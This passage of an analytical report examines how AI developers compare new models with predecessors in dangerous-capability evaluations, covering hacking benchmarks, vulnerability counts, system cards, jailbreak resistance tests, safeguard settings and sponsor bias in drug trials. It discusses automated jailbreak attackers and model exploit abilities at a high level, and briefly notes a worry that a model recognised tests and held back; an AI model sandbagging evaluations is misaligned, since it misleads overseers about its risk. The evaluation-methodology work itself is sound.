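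A moderate improvement in reliability can produce a tenfold rise in success. If an exploit takes ten independent steps that must all work, raising the success rate per step from about 70% to 88% makes the whole exploit about ten times as likely to succeed. The tenfold rise still matters, because an attacker needs the complete exploit.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, with the same harness and limit of 300 turns for every model. Mythos Preview achieved the most serious result, running any code it chose, on 21 of them. No other model in the standard harness achieved this on any flaw. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the researchers behind the benchmark verified the results.

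Mythos Preview's result on a third test looks less impressive given the recent trend. The model stole $35 million in simulated attacks on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency), about 75% more than the next best model. But Cheng and colleagues report that the amount Anthropic's models could steal had recently been doubling every 0.7 months. At that rate, a 75% lead equals about 17 days of progress.

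### Epoch's verdict on exploits

On 11 June, Epoch combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit-writing, into one index. Epoch estimated from the index that the April checkpoint of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

Even the lower limit for Mythos Preview is three months, so the evidence that it was ahead of trend is strong, but how far ahead it was is much less certain. The intervals for the two models overlap, but Epoch points to large gaps between them on the newer, harder tests and considers Mythos Preview much better at exploits.

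The index depends on which tests it includes. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulations and an older version of the smart-contract test. Researchers released the first two after the model came out, when they knew that existing tests were too easy for it. Harder tests were necessary, but older models score near zero on them, which makes it difficult to measure how fast those models had been improving.

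The successor, Mythos 5, was only modestly better at exploits in June, scoring 36.7% on one set of simulated attacks compared with Mythos Preview's 29.2%. Two months is too short to tell whether Mythos Preview was a single jump or part of a faster trend.

### More vulnerabilities, and more money to find them

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations published each month. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

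The number of vulnerabilities people find depends roughly on how much they spend on searching and how many they find per dollar. A rise of 262%, to 3.6 times as many, could come from a model that finds 3.6 times as many per dollar, from 3.6 times as much spending on an equally good model, or from a combination, such as twice the spending and 1.8 times the yield. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in credits when it launched the new model, and OpenAI had its own programme, so the monthly totals can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more spending.

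Mozilla's figures for Firefox help a little because they include a period with the predecessor. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, estimates that Firefox had about 25 security fixes a month in 2025. That rose to about 65 a month in February and March, with Opus 4.6 and a new harness, and to 423 in April, when the same approach with Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of them. Wiblin concludes that the harness and the new model each made a large difference. This is some of the best evidence for a real gain in discovery, but we can't tell how large the gain was without knowing how much searching Mozilla did each month.

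The totals have kept rising, to about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities in June and 2,500 in July, according to Epoch AI. The monthly record before the Mythos announcement was about 490. Epoch AI attributes some of the increase to easier discovery and says greater interest in looking for vulnerabilities may also have contributed. The June and July counts are even weaker evidence about Mythos Preview in particular, because Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

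### One small finding in curl

Daniel Stenberg, the most often quoted sceptic, leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier tools and called the hype "primarily marketing". According to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, the scan reported five vulnerabilities, of which Stenberg's team judged one to be real but of low severity, three to be false alarms and one to be an ordinary bug.

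Stenberg could compare Mythos Preview with earlier tools, which most of Anthropic's partners did not describe in any detail. But the comparison was unfair to Mythos Preview, as Stenberg partly acknowledges, because the earlier tools had searched first and the developers had already fixed the easier flaws those tools found.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An old tool can find 60 of them, and a new one can find the same 60 plus 20 more. If the old tool goes first and the developers fix what it finds, the new tool will find only 20, a third as many as the old tool found, even though it is better. The fair comparison is to run both tools on the version of the program from before the fixes.

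Stenberg also had little control over the scan. In a passage quoted by bubbles.town, he says he signed a contract for access but was never given it, and then received an offer to have someone else involved instead. He did praise the rest of the report, which clearly described about twenty bugs, with barely any false alarms.

Epoch took the small number of findings to mean that earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could have found in curl. But later discoveries make it doubtful that few flaws were left. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that, after the Mythos scan, a community effort found 18 vulnerabilities, which the developers fixed in a single release. In October, Stenberg announced 22 more, including one of high severity, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. He doesn't say what found them. The earlier tools and the Mythos scan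 had evidently missed many flaws, so the single finding in May may reflect a limited search as much as the model's limits.

### What small models could recognise

AISLE, a security company, argued that much cheaper models could do what Mythos Preview had done. It tested eight open-weight models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a major discovery. All eight recognised it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens.

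However, AISLE had given the models the faulty section of code, often with hints. AISLE acknowledged that the results were therefore an upper limit on what the models would achieve if they searched a whole program by themselves. One of Newport's readers quoted this caveat in a comment and added that Newport had listed the same experiment twice, as if two groups had done it.

Finding a flaw in a whole program also requires recognising which code is safe. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections and five contain serious flaws. A model that recognises all five but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe sections will produce about 1,000 false alarms. A second model that recognises all five but wrongly flags only 0.1% will produce about ten. Both models would score 100% on a test made up only of faulty sections, but only the second would save a developer much work.

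AISLE replies that a good harness can narrow the search and supply much of the same context. This is plausible, and Mozilla's results with Opus 4.6 show that a harness can help a lot. But the experiment skipped that narrowing step, so it shows that small models can recognise these flaws and leaves open whether they could have found them.

Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding bugs probably comes mostly from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Testing even this would require a direct comparison with its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues mention that Mozilla had confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs they reported with Opus 4.6, because an existing tool can automatically check whether that kind of bug is real. Mythos Preview therefore could not reduce false alarms for bugs of that kind.

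### What a fixed budget would have settled

The evidence supports Anthropic's claim of a step change in developing exploits. Mythos Preview was far better at this than Opus 4.6 under equal time limits, and very probably several months ahead of the industry's trend. It could also find serious flaws that people had missed for decades, but a step change in finding vulnerabilities remains unproved because nobody has published a comparison that controls for spending.

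Epoch considers Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points perhaps the nearest thing to a benchmark for discovery. With one run each, Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6. But at launch it cost five times as much per token, so if both models used the same number of tokens per run, one run of Mythos Preview cost as much as five runs of Opus 4.6. Those five runs might have mostly repeated the same crashes, or they might have found as many different ones as Mythos Preview did.

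The OpenBSD search would have been a good test of this question. Anthropic could have given each model $20,000, the same harness and the same version of the code. Reviewers who didn't know which model had written each report could then have counted the distinct, genuine flaws at each level of severity and recorded how long they spent rejecting false ones. If Mythos Preview had found 40 flaws and Opus 4.6 had found 35, most of the surge in discoveries would probably have come from extra searching. If Opus 4.6 had found only five, most of it would have come from the model itself. Repeating the test on several programs would have reduced the influence of luck.

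The extra $20,000 for Opus 4.6 would have been 0.02% of the credits Anthropic offered. The result might not matter much to someone deciding how quickly to secure their software. Wiblin argues that the right response depends on what AI can now do and how fast it is improving, not on how much of the change came from one model. But Anthropic had called this model a step change, which is a claim about how much it differs from its predecessors.

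Anthropic could still run the test if it has kept both models. It would have to use the unpatched versions of the programs and keep the models off the internet, so that neither could look up flaws that have since become public.

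## What release documents disclose about earlier models

Most of the main risk tests published with three releases from the autumn of 2026 compare the new model with an earlier one. Critics often complain that developers make claims without such a baseline, which is true of Anthropic's search of OpenBSD with Mythos Preview. But developers more often leave out the margin of error, or the details a reader needs to judge whether the comparison was fair.

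### Six evaluations from three releases

The releases are Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both from September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November. Four of the evaluations come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The fifth comes from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The sixth is Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5, described earlier.

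| Evaluation | Earlier model reported? | Same set-up? | Uncertainty? | Safeguards off? | Comparison without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: three biological prediction tests | Yes | Same tasks | None given | On two of the three | No |
| GPT-6 Astra: resistance to known jailbreaks | Yes, two models | Same prompts | 95% intervals | Production filters off | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra: FrontierCyber hacking challenges | Yes | Same challenges | None given | Not stated | No |
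| GPT-6 Astra: attacks on a real browser and operating system | No | No comparison | None given | Not stated | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: SecureBio's biology tests | Yes | Same tests, some old scores probably reused | Repeated runs | Yes | Experts' scores |
| Mythos 5.1: expert ratings of help with biological weapons | Yes | Same experts | None given | Mostly | No control group |

The most dramatic evaluation is the only one that does not include an earlier model. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, with up to 64 subagents sharing the work. Experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra gained control of the operating system within 12 hours. It took 29 hours to break a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual defences, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI reports no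 attempt by the predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

This doesn't undermine OpenAI's conclusion that Astra has reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, because OpenAI defines that level by what a model can do, not by how it compares with the last one. But OpenAI also calls Astra a significant step up from its predecessors, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated Sol one level lower. The browser test can't show how big the step was, since Sol might have succeeded after 60 hours or not at all.

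FrontierCyber gives a much better idea of the gain. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, a difference of 23 percentage points. OpenAI's card gives no margin of error, but readers can work one out from the counts. Treating the results as independent samples puts the gain between about 15 and 31 points, clearly more than chance would explain.

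The number of tasks in a test isn't always enough to calculate a margin of error. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of 262 tasks within four attempts and Sol solved 68.7%. The tasks come from only 19 programs, so a margin of error calculated as if they were unrelated would be too narrow.

The rarest comparisons are with people who have no AI. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists only one such trial, by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources and Claude. OpenAI's card for Astra mentions earlier laboratory studies with people, but its new biology results come from automated tests, some of which it compares with experts' scores. On one virology test,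 36 experts averaged 22.1% and Astra scored 55.8%. Neither figure is for experts working with Astra, so the gap does not measure uplift.

Six hand-picked evaluations from two developers are weak evidence about the industry. Even in a random sample, five out of six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to almost 100%. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish unusually long documents, so developers that publish less could look much worse. A "yes" in the table means only that a comparison exists.

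### When the listed predecessor misleads

The jailbreak test has the most complete statistics of the six, but its design favours the new model. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, and OpenAI's automated attackers were told to write prompts that worked on earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models' lower scores are therefore expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker not used in Astra's training, which helps to check whether Astra had merely learnt to resist familiar attacks but doesn't remove the bias against the older models.

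Suppose the predecessor resists 70% of these prompts and the new model resists 98%. If the same attackers then spent as long looking for prompts that beat the new model, the predecessor might resist 85% of the second set and the new model 80%. A fair report would include the results for both sets. OpenAI also used attackers that adapt to each model's answers, which is a better basis for comparison, and Astra again did better than earlier models.

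Refusals cause a different problem in tests of dangerous knowledge, because the score depends on how they are counted. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical skills that are rarely written down. Astra scored 63.3%, or 90% if refusals and partial answers count as correct. That works out at 38 correct answers, 16 refused or partial ones and six wrong ones. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores. Leaving out all 16 refused or partial answers here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%.

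A hypothetical predecessor that answered every question and got 52 right would score 87%. Compared with that model, Astra would look 23 points worse by the raw score, about equal if refusals are left out, and 3 points better if refusals count as successes. OpenAI's method is cautious for judging whether a model might be above a danger threshold, but it can't show how much more a model knows than its predecessor if one of them refuses more often. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jump in some of these scores to safety training, not greater capability.

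Taking the better of two results has a similar effect. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein alter its function, OpenAI ran both Astra and a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse. They scored 0.40 and 0.35, and OpenAI reported the higher score in its table. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30. If two runs differ only by luck, the higher score is on average a little over half a standard error too high. Using the higher score is again a sensible precaution for a danger threshold, but a comparison with Sol would need the better of two runs for Sol as well.

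### Tests and models that change between cards

OpenAI warns that scores in its older cards generally can't be compared with those in the new one. For Astra, it changed how it scored ExploitBench, which slightly raised results overall, and improved the grading of another hacking test. It also used a version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks and no time limit, so its percentages can't be compared with Anthropic's for Mythos Preview, which came from 898 tasks with a two-hour limit.

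Developers also keep adding tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out three exploratory ones, including one in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments. A new test like this has no older score to copy, so the developer has to run the predecessor on it. OpenAI did this for at least two of the new biology tests in its September card. On one, predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, Astra scored 0.42 and Sol scored 0.43, so there was no sign of progress.

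Reusing an old score can be reasonable if nothing has changed. SecureBio reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.8% on a test of evading DNA suppliers' order checks. That is the same score as in September, so SecureBio probably didn't run the model again. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%. The newer model scored about 3 points higher than its predecessor on a virology test but lower on two other knowledge tests, and SecureBio concludes that it was not a distinct step change in biology.

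*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that scores on OpenAI's own tests of basic biological risk also declined slightly. Mowshowitz worries that the model may have recognised the tests and held back. SecureBio's results don't rule this out, but they make the small decline less surprising.

OpenAI says the scores its card gives for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. Scores from later versions are useful to someone deciding whether to switch today, but they can't show how much has changed since the older models' original release.

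The documents also change after publication. By the end of September, OpenAI had corrected a wrongly configured health test in the Astra card and removed one chart to reduce confusion. It had also updated some alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. The card's dated change log lets readers check whether OpenAI has replaced a figure they are quoting.

### Results with and without safeguards

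A developer's safeguard settings can affect test results far more than which model it tests. Daybreak Blue is OpenAI's programme for giving security teams a less restricted model. With ordinary access, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable, and GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4%. With Daybreak Blue, Sol completed 90% and Astra 92%. Comparing Astra under Daybreak Blue with Sol under ordinary access would show a gain of 87 points, although the models differ by only about 2 to 3 points when they have the same access.

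Before Astra's release, OpenAI published results from a new exploit test and noted that they reflected Daybreak Blue access, not the default configuration. The note is essential because most customers don't have that access.

In March 2025, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers rarely reported results from both before and after adding safeguards. They count a model as "pre-mitigation" only if it refuses nothing. Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic only results from "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining the term. Meta summed up its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence and didn't specify whether safeguards were on. OpenAI's report on o1 was the best of those they reviewed, with detailed results for both pre- and post-mitigation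 versions.

Bowen and colleagues argue that neither a capability result nor a refusal result is enough by itself. A capable model that refuses dangerous requests may be suitable for a company's own servers but not for open release. A harmless model that refuses nothing may be safe for now, but it is a warning that the developer's safeguards won't work on a more capable model.

A comparison with the predecessor needs four results instead of two, because both models must be tested with and without safeguards. Suppose that, without safeguards, people succeed at a dangerous task 30% of the time with the old model and 40% with the new one. With safeguards, the rates are 25% and 12%. The new model therefore raises the success rate by 10 points if safeguards fail and lowers it by 13 points if they hold. A developer that published only one pair of results would show readers only one of these changes.

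SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows the value of testing one layer at a time. With OpenAI's outer filters off, earlier models had refused every request in the DNA-screening test, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. With the filters on, it also refused every request, so a test of the finished product would have found no difference. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the filters.

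Comparing a new model with more than one earlier model can also be informative. On OpenAI's test of severe biological misuse, GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers 4.2% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.7% and GPT-6 Astra 0.2%. Readers can see from the GPT-5.5 figure that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably slightly less safe on this test than the model before it.

### What companies commit to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best policy in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting methods that others in the group already have.

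These scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, and a company could publish good comparisons without having promised to. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that hasn't defined an acceptable risk has no basis for choosing the margin in a non-inferiority test.

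Anthropic's policy in 2025 contained a numerical rule for comparing models. According to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, a new model needed further risk tests if it was "notably more capable", defined as a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective computing power, or if six months of improvements had accumulated. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Opus 4, though Anthropic ran automated tests anyway. The rule governed only how much testing to do, but it let outsiders see what counted as a large difference.

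Stelling and colleagues also found that some policies had become weaker without a clear explanation, and they recommend change logs for policies as well. Otherwise, a new model could pass where its predecessor would have failed only because the company had changed the test.

### What reporting standards ask about comparators

Medicine has the most developed rules. CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, requires researchers to describe each group's treatment in enough detail for others to repeat it. They must also report each group's results and the estimated difference between groups, with its margin of error. For yes-or-no outcomes, CONSORT recommends giving the difference in both absolute and relative terms.

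Under an extension of CONSORT for non-inferiority trials, researchers should justify the margin and explain whether the comparator is the same as in the trials that first showed it worked. For AI, explaining the comparator would mean stating whether the predecessor in this year's trial is the same version, with the same tools, as in last year's.

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items for medical AI, including the version of the algorithm, how the developer updates it, and how people use it during the trial. Kelly and colleagues propose 33 guidelines for trials of general-purpose AI and ask researchers to keep the same model version throughout the study. Their guidelines are mainly for trials that compare having AI with not having it, but the same precautions would suit a trial comparing two models.

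Kelly and colleagues also set out four levels of openness. At the first level, researchers disclose what they did. At the second they share their data and materials, and at the third an independent party checks them. At the fourth, others repeat the analysis or the study. The strength of a causal claim should depend on the level reached. A claim about a predecessor can't fully reach the fourth level once the developer has withdrawn that model.

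AI companies don't use the word "uplift" consistently. OpenAI has used it for improvements between model versions, whereas most researchers use it for improvements in what people can do. "The model provides 10 points of uplift" could therefore mean either, and naming the comparator removes most of the ambiguity.

STREAM, a 2025 standard, applies to automated tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemical and biological ones, and explicitly excludes trials with people. Its section on baselines concentrates on human performance. A human baseline helps readers interpret a score of 60%, but they can't learn from it whether the previous model scored 30% or 59%.

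Of these standards, CONSORT is the closest fit for a claim that one model is riskier than another, because it requires the same reporting for both groups in a trial. Developers could apply this principle to automated tests by reporting every detail of the set-up for both models.

### What attackers and competitors could learn

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this information. OpenAI did not name the browser and operating system that Astra attacked, since some systems might still be vulnerable. It also keeps its detailed scenarios for biological attacks private but has shown them to selected outside experts. Competitors could learn from a developer's harness, prompts and internal tests, which may have taken months to build.

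These reasons rarely apply to the comparison itself. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges, all but one of which rely on flaws that were not yet public. OpenAI names none of the affected software, yet it reports that Astra solved ten challenges and Sol solved one. An attacker learns nothing from these totals about how to exploit any particular flaw.

Developers already advertise their models' hacking scores, so it would be odd to treat a predecessor's score as the dangerous part, even though total scores could help an attacker choose the most capable model. Information about weak safeguards is more sensitive. If SecureBio had announced the 2.1% refusal rate before OpenAI fixed the problem, it could have shown attackers which layer of safeguards to get past. SecureBio published the figure only after the fix, which protected users and still disclosed the mistake.

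Bowen and colleagues suggest that when publication would be unsafe, companies should give full methods and results to government bodies and tell the public at least whether the model crossed each threshold. That minimum is better than no disclosure, but it isn't enough to compare models. OpenAI's threshold on the virology test is 31%, so a model that scored 35% and a successor that scored 60% would both be reported as "above the threshold".

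The developer would do better to publish both models' totals and give a regulator the results for each task, along with the transcripts, prompts and attack scenarios. The developer could also publish how many tasks only the new model solved and how many only the old one solved. A paired comparison needs these two counts, and publishing them reveals nothing about the tasks themselves. The regulator could then check the published totals against the detailed records.

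### A model statement

Release announcements are usually vaguer than system cards. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol "a step function better than GPT-5.5" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-5.6*), which names the earlier model but not the size of the improvement. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 gives both, claiming output up to 30% faster than the 5.1 models. A claim about risk needs more detail than a claim about speed, but it can still fit in a paragraph.

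For the invented trial, a developer could write:

> In a randomised trial, 40% of 354 people using Model B (version of 1 September) completed the task, compared with 30% of 354 using its predecessor, Model A (version of 1 March), and 10% of 60 using web search alone. Model B's uplift was 10 percentage points over Model A (95% interval 3 to 17) and 30 points over search (21 to 39). Both models had the same tools and time limit, with misuse safeguards off. Before the trial, the developer set 3 points as the largest increase it would call negligible, and the trial did not rule out a larger increase. The trend in earlier models predicted 36%, which is within the margin of error, so the result is not evidence of a step change. The public could already use Model A. These results do not measure the risk from Model B with its safeguards on.

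A developer behind the market leaders would also need to include the best publicly available model. If the developer had results with safeguards on, it should add them for both models. The statement would not help an attacker or reveal the developer's methods.

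## Sponsor bias in drug trials and in AI evaluation

A developer that compares its own models usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish. Drug companies do much the same with their own products, and medical researchers have spent decades measuring how this affects the results. Sponsor bias is the tendency of studies to favour the product of whoever paid for or ran them.

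### When a company tests its own drug

The broadest evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. It pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). For example, if 60% of the other studies found that a treatment worked, about 76% of the sponsored ones would.

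An earlier review of 30 studies, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, gives an odds ratio of 4.05 for favourable results in sponsored studies compared with independent ones. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so for common events this odds ratio is much larger than the ratio of the percentages. If 60% of independent studies are favourable, an odds ratio of 4.05 implies that about 86% of sponsored ones are.

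Recent trials show a similar pattern. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (Gazendam, Slawaska-Eng and colleagues, 2022) examined 157 trials of biologics (medicines derived from living organisms) in three leading journals. The main result was positive in 85% of company-funded trials and 67% of the others. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. According to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*, the researchers say the 2019-2022 results don't necessarily prove bias.

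### Trials between rival products

Comparing a new model with its predecessor is more like testing a drug against an existing drug than against a placebo. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined 192 trials that compared a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, with another drug. When both drugs were statins, the newer one was treated as the drug under test. Among the 95 trials that declared company funding, the odds of a result favouring the tested drug were about 20 times as high when its own maker had paid as when another company had. An increase of that size would raise a 20% chance of a favourable result to 83%. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 4 to 93, but even the lower limit would raise 20% to about 50%.

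Company-funded trials as a whole did not clearly differ from the rest, perhaps because the biases of competing companies cancelled out. Suppose companies A and B each fund 50 trials comparing their two drugs, and each company's drug wins 40 of the trials that company funded. Each drug then wins 50 of the 100 trials, as it might in neutral trials of two equally good drugs. An analyst who compared company-funded trials with independent ones would find no bias.

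This kind of cancellation could help explain a reassuring result in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings* (Naci, Dias and Ades, 2014), which pooled trials of statins. Industry-sponsored trials and others found effects of similar size, according to the summary in *Does industry sponsorship bias research findings?* (Naci, 2014). Another possible reason is that the outcome was a laboratory measurement of cholesterol, which leaves less room for judgement than a psychiatrist's rating of symptoms.

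*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined sponsor bias in trials of schizophrenia drugs. Two doctors read the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials with the drugs' names and doses hidden, and judged that 27 favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials comparing the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company had funded them.

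Some of the drugs really were better than others. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, which pooled 78 studies, found that olanzapine was better than risperidone, and risperidone better than quetiapine. But a doctor who had read only one company's trials could easily have got the ranking wrong.

### Whether companies just back winners

Drug trials are expensive, so companies may fund them mainly when they expect their drug to win. Sponsored drugs would then do better even if the trials were unbiased. This could explain part of the gap between sponsored and independent trials, but it can't easily explain the schizophrenia results, because two competing companies can't both have the better drug.

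The best test of this explanation is *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024), which compares trials of the same pairs of drugs that had different funders. For example, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor funded 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, the same drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its maker was involved. It was also 28 percentage points more likely to rank first, compared with an average of 39%. The difference between funders was largest when both were companies, as expected if competing sponsors push results in opposite directions.

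Oostrom also found that companies fund more effective drugs and test them against weaker competitors. A simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials therefore mixes bias with good judgement about which drugs to back. The 49% figure mostly avoids this because it compares trials of the same pair of drugs. However, it comes mainly from antidepressants, and the effect for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant.

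Selection matters even more in AI. Developers rarely release a flagship model that is worse than the last one, so a new model will beat its predecessor in almost every launch announcement, even if the testing is fair. Counting wins would therefore reveal little about bias. Comparing the gain a developer reports between two models with the gain a competitor or outsider finds between the same two models on the same test would reveal more.

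No AI study of this kind seems to come close to the scale of Oostrom's, and individual cases from 2026 are mixed. ExploitBench's researchers verified the results Anthropic had obtained for its own models. OpenAI's announcement for GPT-6 Astra, however, gave the model's ARC-AGI-3 score with the adapted harness, which was much higher than its score with the standard harness.

### Weak comparators and wrong doses

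A company can make its drug more likely to succeed in a trial by not testing it against a strong competitor. Seidler, Hunter and colleagues (2019), in *Associations between industry involvement and study characteristics*, examined all 1,433 trials of treatments and other interventions added to the Australian and New Zealand trial registry in 2017. Active controls, such as an existing treatment, appeared in 40% of trials with industry involvement and 58% of those without. Selective publication can't explain this difference, because the registry includes unpublished trials. But industry trials were more often at an early stage, when a placebo may be the right choice, and the comparison does not adjust for this.

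Other studies find a gap in the same direction. Dunn, Mandl and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Industry Sponsorship on Comparator Selection in Trial Registrations*, looked at 228 drug trials for neuropsychiatric conditions in children. They found that 8% of industry-funded trials compared the drug with another drug, against 17% of the rest. In the trials of biologics, Gazendam and colleagues state that 78% of company-funded trials used a placebo or no comparator, but the counts in their table give 68%. The figure for other trials was 49%.

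A company that chooses a real competitor can still give it at the wrong dose. By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses added side effects but no benefit. Heres and colleagues found that its maker used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials, while competitors allowed up to 12 mg in some of theirs. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which excluded its most effective dose of 20 mg. Heres and colleagues stress that their analysis can't prove these choices changed the results.

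The equivalent in AI is the unequal elicitation described earlier. The clearest recent example is the CyberGym comparison, in which better harness settings for Opus 4.6 later cut Mythos Preview's lead by almost half. Anthropic published the correction itself, so this looks like an honest mistake. The mistake still favoured the new product, though one case can't show whether such mistakes usually do.

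If a developer wants to show that a new model adds little risk, it has the opposite incentive, and benefits from making the predecessor look as dangerous as possible. Drug companies can do something similar with side effects by testing the new drug against too high a dose of the older one, which can make the new drug look safer. Readers therefore need to know what a developer is trying to show before they can judge whether its choice of comparator favors that claim.

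### Convenient measures of success

Patients take statins to avoid heart attacks and strokes, but 98% of the trials that Bero and colleagues examined reported only surrogate outcomes, such as cholesterol levels. Surrogates are quicker and cheaper to measure and are often a useful guide, but they can improve without much benefit to patients. In one company-funded trial that Gazendam and colleagues mention, a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than two older drugs but showed no significant clinical benefit over them.

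Most AI benchmarks are surrogates too, since few people want a model for its benchmark scores. The direct evidence that developers could raise a surrogate score without much wider improvement comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on different amounts of Arena data while keeping the total amount of training fixed. As the Arena's share of the data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the training had limited benefits on other tasks.

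Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about 20% of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that models may become overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard. This evidence doesn't prove that any particular company trained its models this way, but it does show that a company could gain a large advantage by doing so. It also shows that customers might learn little from a higher Arena score about how well a model performs in other uses.

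The equivalent in a risk assessment would be a test that is unlikely to detect danger. For example, a developer could measure what a model knows about laboratory work without testing whether it can guide someone through a procedure. A low score would be accurate but would give little reassurance about the model's risk.

### Results that nobody publishes

If a company runs several trials and publishes only the successful ones, the published record can be misleading even if each published trial is reported honestly. Oostrom found that trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well. This link was much weaker for drugs whose makers were not involved.

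The 77 unpublished trials in Oostrom's data can be used to estimate how much this matters. Adding each of them once reduces the sponsorship effect by 20%. From 2006 to 2010, however, only about one in four relevant registered antidepressant trials had results in the data. If the missing trials resemble the 77, including them would reduce the effect by about 90%. That is a strong assumption, because the trials companies have hidden most thoroughly may be quite different.

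In 2005 leading medical journals began to publish trials only if companies had registered them before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect was smaller after that, and smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. Other rules and habits were changing at the same time, so registration may explain only part of the decline.

Hiding results is much cheaper in AI evaluation than in drug trials. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, whereas an AI developer can often repeat a benchmark for a few thousand dollars and report only the best run. The developer does not have to list the other runs in any registry.

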